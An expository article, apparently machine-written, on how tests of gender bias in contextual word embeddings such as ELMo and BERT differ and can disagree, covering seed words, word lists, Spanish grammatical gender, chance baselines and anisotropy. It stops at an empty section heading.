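# Choosing a test for gender bias in contextual embeddings: whether direct-bias, clustering and classification tests agree

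## What the tests measure and what it would mean for them to agree

A language model turns each word it processes into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. The model learns these numbers from large bodies of text, and they can reflect gender stereotypes in that text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News articles completed the analogy in its title with "homemaker". Researchers have since devised several tests for gender bias in embeddings. These tests do not all measure the same property, so a model can look mildly biased on one and heavily biased on another. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) found that most publications on gender bias use only one definition of it, so single studies rarely reveal these differences.

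### Vectors, cosine and projection

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose a toy embedding gives "she" the vector (0.6, 0.8), "he" the vector (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" the vector (0.28, 0.96). All three arrows have length 1, and those for "she" and "he" lean to opposite sides of the vertical.

The cosine of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

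cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For "nurse" and "she" this gives 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, and for "nurse" and "he" it gives 0.600. The difference between the two numbers suggests bias, as Bolukbasi and colleagues argue. The high first number is weak evidence of bias by itself, since a nurse is a person and words for people tend to lie close together.

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0). Scaled to length 1, this becomes (1, 0), the gender direction of the toy embedding. In practice one pair of words is too noisy, so researchers take several definitional pairs (she and he, woman and man, daughter and son) and compute the line along which the pairs differ most consistently. A word's projection is how far its vector extends along the gender direction. In the toy embedding, "nurse" has a projection of 0.28 and "plumber", at (−0.10, 0.995), has a projection of −0.10, where the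 minus sign marks the male side.

A vector's projection onto the gender direction is its cosine with that direction multiplied by the vector's length, so the two are equal for vectors of length 1. Doubling "nurse" to (0.56, 1.92) doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.28. The vectors inside language models vary in length, so two studies that both report a word's lean may be reporting different quantities. The arithmetic is otherwise the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers per word or more.

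### One profession in two sentences

Word2vec and GloVe, the standard methods of the mid-2010s, produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. ELMo, BERT and current large language models produce contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the surrounding sentence and on the model layer the researcher takes it from.

*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares the sentence "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" with a version that uses "he". A static embedding has the same vector for "secretary" in both, but ELMo produces two different vectors because it processes the whole sentence first. Zhao and colleagues took 400 sentences that contained a gendered word, swapped the gender in each, and subtracted one of the occupation word's two vectors from the other. Two directions stood out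 in these differences, whereas earlier work on static embeddings had found one. The first separated "he" sentences from "she" sentences. The second separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". Zhao and colleagues interpret the first as gender from the context and the second as gender attached to the occupation, though they base this on a plot of a few sentence pairs.

If they are right, a contextual vector for "secretary" mixes a fact about the person in the sentence with an association that belongs to the word, and the two can conflict. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch, gave it short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), and projected the profession's vector onto a gender direction. The vector often stayed on the stereotyped side despite the pronoun. This shows that context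 does not automatically overwrite a stereotype, though the model was trained on only about 26 million words, and one trained on more text might well do better.

This complicates testing, because how far *plumber* leans toward one gender can change with every sentence in a contextual embedding, whereas a static embedding gives the word a single value.

### Three things called gender bias

"Mother" is female by meaning, and a model that lost this information would be worse at English, whereas "nurse" has only a stereotyped association with gender. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the difference with two prompts. A model should strongly favour "he" after "The king laughed because", but have no strong preference between pronouns after "The salesperson laughed because". The third thing is unequal treatment by a system. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov,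 2022) gives the example of a CV filter that selects qualified men more often than equally qualified women.

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes lexical gender, as in "mother", from social gender, which leads many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" to picture a woman. It also distinguishes referential gender, which a pronoun expresses when it refers to a particular person. Referential gender matters for contextual embeddings because a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. When the vector for "secretary" shifts towards the female side in a sentence where "she" refers to the secretary, the shift reflects information given in the sentence, and it would be odd to count that as bias.

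Tests on vectors respond to gender by meaning and to stereotyped association, and they have trouble telling the two apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that carry a stereotype, such as "sewing". They then sorted each word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". This rule matched the crowd on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, so a word's lean along she–he says almost nothing about which sort of word it is. (The same embedding does hold the distinction, but along a different direction, which the usual bias scores ignore.)

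Gender stereotypes and factual gender are also hard to separate in newer models. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) isolated the part of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that handles stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse identifies as". That part alone matched the full model's performance on factual prompts such as "She identifies as". When they switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped predictions, the average probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%.

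The researcher has to use the word list to separate words that are gendered by definition, like "mother", from words that are gendered by stereotype, like "nurse". If "waitress" is mistakenly included in a list of neutral professions, the bias score goes up simply because the word refers to a woman.

These tests cannot measure unequal treatment. A score computed from vectors is an internal measure, and the CV filter calls for a behavioural measure, computed from what a system does on a task. The literature has often blurred this distinction. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motive, and four proposed a technique that measured or reduced it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite downstream harms as motivation without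 measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues add that stereotyping is itself a harm, so internal measures have some use even where nobody has linked them to a decision about a person.

### Four tests and two questions

The direct-bias test, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, averages the absolute cosine between the gender direction and each of a set of supposedly neutral words, usually professions. In the toy embedding, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.28 and "plumber" has a cosine of −0.10, so the direct bias is 0.19.

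The clustering test starts with a list of biased words, usually those furthest toward either end of a static embedding's gender direction. It then uses k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance, to split the words' vectors into two groups. The score is the share of words whose group matches their male or female label.

The neighbour test measures the share of each profession's nearest neighbours that are male- or female-stereotyped words. The score is the correlation between that share and the profession's original bias, meaning its projection in a static embedding.

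In the classification test, a researcher trains a classifier on part of a biased word list to predict each word's stereotyped gender from its vector. The score is the classifier's accuracy on words outside its training set.

The last three tests come from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examines what bias remains in static embeddings after debiasing, that is, after someone has altered the vectors to reduce gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg object to relying on the gender direction because it is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. "Nurse" can lose its closeness to "she" and still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Direct bias uses only the gender direction, while the other three tests use the whole vector.

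But a test that uses the whole vector can mistake shared subject matter for gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. Direct bias is still in use. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies it, with 50 supposedly neutral words, to embeddings trained for a study of what language models write.

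Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, applied all four tests to ELMo. They asked whether contextual embeddings contain gender bias, and how much compared with ordinary and debiased static embeddings. They also asked whether different tests identify the bias in a similar way, and which test detects it best. Their tests did not all agree, which makes the question about similarity more interesting. That question is also harder to define, because "in a similar way" can mean at least four things.

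### Four senses of agreement

The tests agree in the weakest sense when both find that bias is present. Even this requires a baseline for each test, and the baselines are not obvious. With equal numbers of male and female words, two clusters drawn at random match the labels slightly more than half the time. Direct bias is also above zero for meaningless vectors, since a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any fixed direction.

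Two tests can also agree by ranking models or training corpora in the same order. Someone choosing the less biased of two models needs this kind of agreement and can ignore each test's units.

Agreement on individual words is a stricter standard. Two tests could each place 80 of 100 professions on the expected side but miss a different 20, so that their totals match even though they disagree on 40 words. The neighbour test is unusual because its score already measures this kind of agreement, and is high when projection and neighbourhood pick out the same professions.

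In the fourth sense, two tests agree if their scores respond similarly when someone removes gender information from the vectors. If one score drops sharply and the other hardly moves, the tests were measuring different things, however well they matched before. Gonen and Goldberg based their case against debiasing on this kind of disagreement.

The figures below are invented.

| Embedding | Direct bias | Clustering accuracy |
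|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 72% |
| Model B | 0.11 | 84% |
| Model C | 0.08 | 96% |
| Model C, gender direction removed | 0.00 | 93% |

If we assume 300 dimensions and a few hundred words, all three original models score above the baseline on both tests, so the tests agree that each model is biased. But they rank the models in opposite order, with model C the least biased by direct bias and the most biased by clustering. Removing the gender direction from model C eliminates its direct bias and lowers its clustering accuracy by three points. We can't tell from the totals whether the tests flag the same words. A researcher who reported only the first three rows could truthfully say that two independent tests confirm the bias, but this would not help a reader choose a model.

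### What binary labels leave out

Nearly all of this work assumes two genders. Cao and Daumé examined a random sample of about 150 language-technology papers that mention gender. Of the 84 that dealt with social gender, 92.8% treated it as binary. Of the 56 where English pronouns were relevant, only 3.5% considered singular "they" or neopronouns such as "ze".

The tests are built on the assumption that gender is binary. Each definitional pair matches a female word with a male one, the gender direction has two ends, and the clustering test allows two groups. A word that projects to zero might be neutral, strongly associated with both women and men, or associated with non-binary people, and its score would be the same in each case. Orgad and Belinkov think that research on non-binary genders would need new methods. Adding a third label to the existing word lists would still leave the gender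 direction with only two ends.

*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) extends the criticism beyond the labels. It argues that methods based on word vectors treat bias as either present or absent, and treat the relation between genders as symmetrical, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. Some evidence goes against this symmetry even when only two genders are considered. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover a person's gender from ELMo's vector for their occupation, and it was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. An average absolute cosine can't show such a gap because it discards the sign.

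Some failures do not affect any of the four scores. Cao and Daumé used texts by and about transgender people to test five systems that link pronouns to the people they refer to. The systems detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", around 90% of "they" and around 13% of neopronouns, and two of the five never detected a neopronoun.

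## Choosing the words, labels and sentences

Before running any of the four tests, a researcher must choose definitional pairs, a list of professions, a labelled list of biased words, a corpus, a way of drawing sentences from it, and a rule for turning the model's output into one vector per word. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) names the seed words, the sentences and the method of producing vectors as the main influences on an internal measure, apart from the measure itself. Seed words are those a researcher picks to stand for a concept, such as "she" and "he" for gender.

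### Definitional pairs

Many studies take their ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues: she–he, her–his, herself–himself, female–male, woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, mother–father, daughter–son and Mary–John. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used each pair to sort the crowd's definitional words into male and female, daughter–son got 93% right and Mary–John 75%. When only one pair can be used, they prefer she–he because both words are common and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also mean mankind or be a verb or an exclamation.

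Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, checked how much the choice of pair matters. Using word2vec vectors for 320 professions, they recorded whether each fell on the male or female side for each of the ten pairs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the cosine measure behind direct bias, kappa across the ten pairs was 0.45, and only about a quarter of the professions stayed on the same side every time. On a closely related projection measure, "surgeon" is male along she–he and female along woman–man.

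Geometry accounts for much of this. The ten difference vectors (she minus he, woman minus man and so on) have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is very high for word vectors but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If a word's vector pointed in a random direction, two difference vectors 60 degrees apart would disagree about whether it leans female or male one time in three. Professions with a weak lean will therefore often change sides from one pair to another, even if every pair captures gender reasonably well.

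Combining ten word pairs into one gender direction should average out some of the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested each pair separately, so their figures probably overstate how unstable the combined direction is. The figures apply in full to anything computed from a single pair, such as the standard list of biased words, which comes from "he" and "she" alone.

The two words in a pair also have to match. Subtracting "he" from "she" cancels most of what the words share and leaves gender, but subtracting "son" from "she" also leaves the difference between a noun and a pronoun. When Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, shuffled the ten pairs in vectors trained on New York Times articles, the single dominant direction disappeared. Shuffling pairs about social class, such as richest–poorest, made the first direction stronger, so a strong first direction does not prove that the pairs were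 well matched. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote these experiments from scratch, reproduced most of the results and also found such exceptions.

Antoniak and Mimno also collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers. They used several published sets for "female" to measure how close words for women were to unpleasant words in reviews of romance and history books. With some sets the two genres looked alike, and with others they differed widely. One of the sets included "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", which are stereotypically female rather than female by definition. They expect contextual embeddings to behave the same way but tested only static ones.

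Translating the pairs can spoil them too. Klein and colleagues point out that Dutch *zij* means both "she" and "they".

### Professions and biased words

The usual profession list also comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues and has about 320 entries. Basta and colleagues used it in their 2019 paper and again in a longer one, *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings* (2020). Christine Basta's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022), describes experiments on four English corpora and one Spanish corpus. The list includes words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", which is among the professions that Basta counts in a corpus of TED talks. The form of the word also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" leans male along the she–he direction, while "surgeons" leans female.

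In a static embedding, each profession counts once towards direct bias. Basta averages over sentences instead, so common professions dominate. "Citizen", which is hardly a profession, appears 2,408 times in Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The direct-bias test used 19,821 lines, so this word may account for about an eighth of the score. Averaging within each profession first, and then across professions, would avoid this.

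The clustering and classification tests need lists of biased words, and Basta and colleagues used two from Gonen and Goldberg. Gonen and Goldberg started with the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in word2vec. They dropped very long entries and any with capitals, digits or punctuation, then removed words on existing lists of inherently gendered terms, such as "mother", which left 26,189 entries. They projected each remaining vector onto the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she" and kept the words with the most extreme projections in each direction, 500 per gender for clustering and 2,500 per gender for classification.

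The larger list includes almost a fifth of the vocabulary, so many of its words can lean only mildly toward one gender. Even the smaller list mixes different kinds of words. The most extreme female words include "petite", "breastfeeding" and "mums", the last of which the filter missed. The male words include "burly" and "hero", and further down "knee surgery", presumably because news articles report so many injuries to male athletes.

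### What the labels record

The words in these lists are labelled male or female by the side of he minus she on which their word2vec vectors fall, not by asking people. Suppose k-means on ELMo's vectors matches 70% of the labels. The other 30% may include words with no gender association in ELMo, as well as words for which ELMo's vectors reflect the real stereotype and word2vec's don't. The score counts both as an absence of bias. Clustering and classification accuracy therefore measure agreement with an older projection, which may not match what people believe.

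The test is most circular when it is applied to word2vec, because the labels come from the same vectors that the test sorts. A near-perfect score is then unsurprising, and it is a poor baseline for ELMo, which has to match labels from a different model trained on different text. Basta acknowledges that each corpus may have its own biased words, but keeps the old lists because scores based on different lists could not be compared. That is a reasonable choice, but the labels still depend on word2vec.

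How well does the old projection track stereotypes? Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten American crowd workers judge each occupation as female-stereotyped, male-stereotyped or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the she–he projection was 0.51. Between the projections in word2vec and those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, it was 0.81. The labels are evidently not a quirk of word2vec, but the two embeddings agree with each other better than word2vec agrees with people. (Some of the shortfall may be noise, since ten raters per word is not many.)

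Zhang and colleagues compared the cosine measure with the Bem Sex Role Inventory of 1974, a hand-made list of traits that people considered desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". Agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.35 for she–he, 0.07 for woman–man and 0.17 on average over the ten pairs. The inventory is too old to be a gold standard, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such traits may seldom occur near words like "he" and "she". But the average kappa was only 0.42 even for animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", whose gender a dictionary can usually settle.

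Each alternative source of labels has drawbacks. Human ratings come closest to what "stereotype" means, but they reflect whoever does the rating, and Antoniak and Mimno warn that crowds can add their own prejudices to a list. Labour statistics avoid that problem, and *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) used them to choose its professions so that it could compare a model's bias with the real workforce. But they record who does a job, not what people believe about it. They also tend to be American and don't cover words like "diet" or "hero". Hand-made lists are usually short and become outdated.

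For professions, at least, a researcher can score the same vectors against several sets of labels. If labels based on crowd ratings and workforce shares give similar results to the word2vec labels, the circularity has probably had little effect.

### Words missing from the corpus

A contextual vector is computed for a word in a sentence, so the test excludes any listed word that never occurs in the corpus. Basta's counts show how many words this removes. The 200 professions are the 100 most female-biased and the 100 most male-biased.

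| Corpus | Lines | Professions found, of 200 | Clustering words found, of 1,000 | Classification words found, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 157,895 | 144 | 700 | 3,637 |
| News | 174,441 | 114 | 640 | 3,447 |
| PubMed | 287,811 | 68 | 409 | 2,223 |
| Europarl | 1,965,734 | 142 | 740 | 3,923 |

For PubMed, a corpus of medical texts, the thesis lists 68 professions in its table but 64 in its text. Either way, about a third of the list remains, which is too few for a neighbour test that looks for 100 neighbours. So few remain because medical texts rarely mention professions such as architect or nanny. Corpus size is not the reason, since PubMed has more lines than the TED talks or the news.

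These losses make it risky to compare corpora, since two scores may differ only because they cover different words. The balance of labels also varies. In the news corpus, 42% of the surviving clustering words are female, so calling every word male would score 58%. In the TED talks the split is almost even, so the same guess would score about 50%. Basta avoids ranking the four corpora for reasons like these. Anyone who wants a ranking should score every corpus on the words common to all four and report how many there are.

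### Sampling sentences

The 2019 study by Basta and colleagues used 464,947 lines of English news. For direct bias, they used the sentences that contained a profession but excluded any that also contained a definitional word. For example, they excluded sentences like "He was my doctor" because "he" would add gender information to ELMo's vector for "doctor". In the later experiments, they also excluded sentences with other gendered nouns, such as "congressman".

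The filter misses some gendered sentences. It removes a sentence about Mary, because Mary and John form a definitional pair, but keeps "Susan is my doctor". Basta and colleagues describe the filter only for direct bias, so in the other tests the sentence used to get a vector for "diet" may well contain "she".

Filtering also narrows the question to what the model associates with a profession when the sentence doesn't indicate gender. Klein and colleagues, by contrast, included the pronoun deliberately. They took their professions from templates (fixed sentences) but learned their gender direction from thousands of gendered words in natural Dutch text. Templates avoid the variation in topic that comes with natural sentences, but *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* questions whether templates meant to carry no meaning of their own leave the bias score unaffected.

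Clustering, classification and the neighbour test need one vector per word. With several, k-means could put "nanny" in both groups. Basta and colleagues picked one random sentence for each word and repeated each test ten times with new sentences. The gap between the best and worst runs shows how much the result depends on which sentences are drawn. In the later experiments, the gap for clustering was at most three points in three of the corpora but reached 22 points in PubMed, where a single run would have been nearly useless. The repeats cover only part of the uncertainty, because the word list stays the same.

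### Layers and word pieces

ELMo produces three layers of vectors for each word. The lower layers capture more of the syntax and the higher ones more of the context. Basta reports results for the top layer and for all three layers joined end to end, finds little difference, and advises choosing a layer on other grounds. But the choice seems to matter more than that for the neighbour test, whose correlation on the TED talks was 0.160 in the top layer and 0.501 in the joined vectors. Single runs varied by 0.3 or more, but both figures are averages of ten runs, so sentence choice is unlikely to explain the gap.

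The layer may matter more in BERT. Klein and colleagues cite earlier work in which debiasing had its strongest effect in layers 7 to 10. Reporting results from several layers is safer than picking one in advance.

BERT and current large language models split many words into pieces and give each piece its own vector. ELMo gives each word a single vector, and Basta and colleagues chose it for that reason. If a model splits "hairdresser" into "hair" and "dresser", the researcher can use the vector for the first piece, the vector for the last, or the average of the two. In later work on translation models, Basta used the first piece, which is defensible in a model that uses the whole sentence at once. Most current language models work from left to right, so the vector for "hair" is not affected by "dresser", and the last piece or an average is a better choice. For the same reason, a pronoun that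 comes after the profession cannot affect the profession's vector in these models.

One could keep only the words that the model does not split into subwords, but this would remove mostly rare professions and shrink the list again. The same rule should apply to every word and every model.

Another option is to use a single vector for the whole sentence. Tan and Celis (2019) argue against this in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*. In their experiments on models such as BERT and GPT-2, the word's own vector revealed biases that the sentence vector missed. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), embedding-based scores can depend heavily on this choice, as well as on the choice of templates and seed words.

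### Spanish, where grammar has gender

Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender. The word for water is feminine, which has nothing to do with women, but a nurse is *enfermero* or *enfermera* depending on the person's gender. An embedding that associates *enfermera* with women reflects Spanish grammar, so the English tests can wrongly count that association as bias.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, deal with this by computing two directions. The first, d_PCA, comes from definitional pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* (woman and man), as in English. The second, d_g, comes from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most of them words for things. Linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the direction which best separates two labelled groups, supplies this grammatical direction. Zhou and colleagues then subtract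 the part of the first direction that runs along the second:

d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

The remainder, d_s, is at right angles to the grammatical direction, and they call it the semantic gender direction. In their static Spanish vectors, the cosine between d_PCA and the grammatical direction was 0.389, so the subtraction removes about 15% of the squared length of d_PCA.

Basta applied this recipe to Spanish ELMo vectors and 174,441 lines of news. Even the first direction took a lot of work, because swapping the gender of a Spanish sentence means changing articles, adjectives and professions as well as the word or two that usually change in English. Basta's team checked 5,848 lines by hand, which ruled out repeating the study on other corpora.

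The grammatical direction in Basta's study barely separates masculine from feminine nouns. It predicted grammatical gender with 45% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Zhou and colleagues reached 92% for Spanish nouns in static vectors. Subtracting Basta's direction cannot remove much grammatical gender, so the study's "semantic" direction probably still contains a good deal of it.

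This affects how to interpret the direct-bias scores, which were 0.1215 for feminine profession forms and 0.0572 for masculine ones. (Basta gives 0.098 for the two together, although the line counts imply about 0.086.) Basta concludes that the feminine forms are more biased. Zhou and colleagues found the same asymmetry in static vectors and also count it as bias, but they test whether the two forms of each profession lean equally far in opposite directions. That is better than measuring how far *enfermera* leans by itself. But a feminine form normally refers to a woman, while a masculine form can also be generic, so some asymmetry would remain even if speakers held no stereotypes. Klein and colleagues cite similar evidence from German, where feminine job titles associate more strongly with women even in professions with roughly equal numbers of men and women.

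For clustering and classification, Basta made new word lists from a Spanish word2vec embedding, one from the extremes of its semantic direction and one from the extremes of its grammatical direction, so the labels are circular in the same way as the English ones. Many words were again missing from the corpus, and the semantic list for clustering shrank from 1,000 words to 254. On the grammatically biased words, classification reached 99.05% and clustering 93.27%, as one would expect if the tests were detecting grammar. These results also show that ELMo's vectors contain grammatical gender, at least for the most extreme words, so the failure to find a grammatical direction looks like a fault of the procedure.

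On the semantically biased words, classification reached 94.25% and clustering 84.48%. Basta takes these scores as evidence that the vectors group words by stereotype too. They may be, but they are well above the scores for English news, and grammar could explain much of the difference. Words associated with women in Spanish are often grammatically feminine, so a classifier that had learned only grammar could still get most of the labels right. Running both tests on feminine nouns alone, and then on masculine nouns alone, would separate the two explanations, because all the nouns in each run would have the same grammatical gender.

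## Measuring direct bias along a gender direction

To measure direct bias, a researcher first finds the gender direction and then measures how closely the vectors for professions align with it. The first step is easy in a static embedding, where "she" and "he" have one vector each. For ELMo, Basta and colleagues sampled sentences containing a definitional word, swapped the word for its opposite-gender counterpart, ran both versions through the model and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. "She closed the door" and "He closed the door" would give one such difference. Because the rest of the sentence is the same, the subtraction cancels much of the context's effect.

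Each sentence gives a slightly different vector, and principal component analysis summarises these vectors by finding the line along which they vary most, called the first principal component. This component, scaled to length 1, serves as the gender direction.

Standard software can remove the gender direction at this step, because it first subtracts the average of the vectors it receives. If every difference runs from the male word to the female one, that average is roughly the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its words, which produces two opposite vectors that average to zero. Entering each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, has the same effect.

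Any set of vectors has a first principal component, even if it is meaningless, so the share of variance it explains needs to be compared with the share for random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in word2vec the first component explains most of the variance among the ten standard pairs. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, it would explain roughly 13%.

Basta and colleagues compared ELMo's differences between gendered word pairs with vectors of random words. The first principal component stood out in ELMo too, though less than in word2vec, and they suggest that this may indicate less bias. That seems doubtful, because the component's share of the variance measures how consistently a model separates "she" from "he", which differ in gender by definition. Variation between sentences could lower that share without making any profession more neutral. A closer comparison would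 swap random pairs of ungendered words in the same way and subtract their vectors, so that both sets consist of differences.

### The formula and what the absolute value hides

Bolukbasi and colleagues define direct bias as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where N is the set of supposedly neutral words, |N| is their number, g is the gender direction and the sum runs over every word w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts as 1, however slight, which Bolukbasi and colleagues think might suit a setting such as college admissions. In practice no real vector has an overlap of exactly zero, so every embedding would score 1. At c = 1 the formula is the plain average of absolute cosines, the version Basta and colleagues used. A larger exponent gives more weight to the words that lean furthest.

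Suppose four professions have cosines of 0.30, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.04, where positive means closer to the female side. At c = 1 the direct bias is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.16. At c = 2 it is about 0.035, and almost two thirds of that comes from the first profession.

The absolute value keeps male and female leans from cancelling out, but it discards the direction of each lean. These three invented embeddings have the same direct bias.

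| | Embedding A | Embedding B | Embedding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| librarian | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| plumber | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| engineer | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Direct bias | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average with signs kept | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Words on the stereotyped side | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Embedding A follows the stereotypes, embedding B reverses them, and embedding C puts every profession on the female side. Most people would call only embedding A stereotyped. A study should therefore report the signed average and a measure of fit with stereotypes, such as the correlation between signed cosines and crowd ratings. Researchers can get both from numbers they have already computed.

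It is also useful to list the words at each extreme. In word2vec, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lie furthest toward "she", as expected if the direction captures stereotypes. The words furthest toward "he" are "maestro", "skipper" and "protege", which fit stereotypes less obviously.

### What a random direction would score

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a direct bias of 0.08 for word2vec. Basta and colleagues measured 0.03 for ELMo and concluded that the gender component is smaller in contextual embeddings. But the two embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, and cosines shrink as dimensions are added, even for vectors unrelated to gender.

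The size of this effect is easy to calculate. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random vector is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so a random direction should score about

√(2 / (πd))

Word2vec has 300 dimensions and one ELMo layer has 1,024. Basta and colleagues do not say whether they used one layer or all three joined end to end, so the table covers both cases.

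| Embedding | Dimensions | Published direct bias | Chance level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 0.08 | 0.046 | 1.7 |
| ELMo, if one layer | 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 1.2 |
| ELMo, if three layers joined | 3,072 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 2.1 |

If Basta and colleagues used a single layer, and its profession vectors aligned with the gender direction 1.7 times as much as expected by chance, as word2vec's do, ELMo would score about 0.043. The extra dimensions would then account for 0.037 of the 0.05 gap between the published scores, or about three quarters of it. ELMo still comes out as less biased, but only by a small margin, and a score that rounds to 0.03 could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 times chance. If they joined the three layers instead, the ranking reverses and ELMo is the more biased of the two.

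The published scores suggest that professions in word2vec lean further along the gender direction than expected by chance. They do not show whether the same is true of ELMo, or that ELMo is less biased than word2vec.

Basta and colleagues attribute the lower score to context, since each profession has a different vector in every sentence. That may be part of the explanation. Variation unrelated to gender also pulls the average absolute cosine toward the chance level. It can't cancel out because the formula takes absolute values before averaging. A low score could therefore mean that ELMo's profession vectors are noisy along the gender direction rather than neutral.

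The formula for chance assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions. Real vectors do not, so it is safer to measure chance on the model itself. One can take a few hundred random pairs of ungendered words, turn each pair into a direction, and compute the direct bias of the same professions along each direction. If the gender direction scores higher than nearly all of these, the professions align with it more than they would by chance.

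### A component that all the vectors share

Contextual embeddings are strongly anisotropic, meaning that their vectors are far from evenly spread across directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which would be zero if the vectors were evenly spread. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so any two words there pointed in nearly the same direction. ELMo and BERT were also anisotropic, generally more so in higher layers, except in ELMo's input layer, which does not use context. One can picture each vector as the sum of a large component that all words share and a smaller one that distinguishes the word.

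The shared component distorts direct bias in two ways. Suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "plumber" is (−0.6, −0.8, 0), with the gender direction along the first axis. Their cosines with it are 0.6 and −0.6, so the direct bias is 0.6. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both doesn't change the gender information but makes the vectors more than three times as long. The cosines shrink to 0.19 and −0.19, and the direct bias falls to 0.19. If the shared component also points partly along the gender direction, as (0.9, 0, 3) does, the cosines become 0.44 and 0.10. Both professions now lean female, and the direct bias is 0.27.

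If random words have an average cosine of a, the component they share makes up about a fraction a of each vector's squared length. Cosines with any direction at right angles to that component are then multiplied by about √(1 − a). When a is 0.6, they shrink by over a third, and when it is 0.99, by nine tenths. GPT-2's last layer could therefore have a direct bias near zero however much gender information it contains. The chance level shrinks too, so the figures for ELMo in the table above may be too high.

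Centring removes the problem. The researcher averages the vectors of a large sample of words in context, taken from the same layer, and subtracts this average from every profession's vector before computing cosines. The gender direction does not change, because subtracting the same vector from "she" and "he" leaves their difference the same. Ethayarajh notes earlier evidence that subtracting the mean also improves static embeddings on several tasks.

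The average subtracted from the embeddings determines which point counts as neutral. If it is the average of general vocabulary, the score measures whether professions lean further toward one gender than ordinary words do. If it is the midpoint of the definitional pairs, the score measures whether professions lie nearer to the female words or the male ones. Subtracting the average of the professions is a mistake if the signed average matters, because it makes their projections average to zero and would hide a model's tendency to treat all of them as male.

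Without centring, a projection of zero onto the gender direction is not necessarily neutral, even in a static embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of zero in word2vec, with "female" further from it.

### One direction or several

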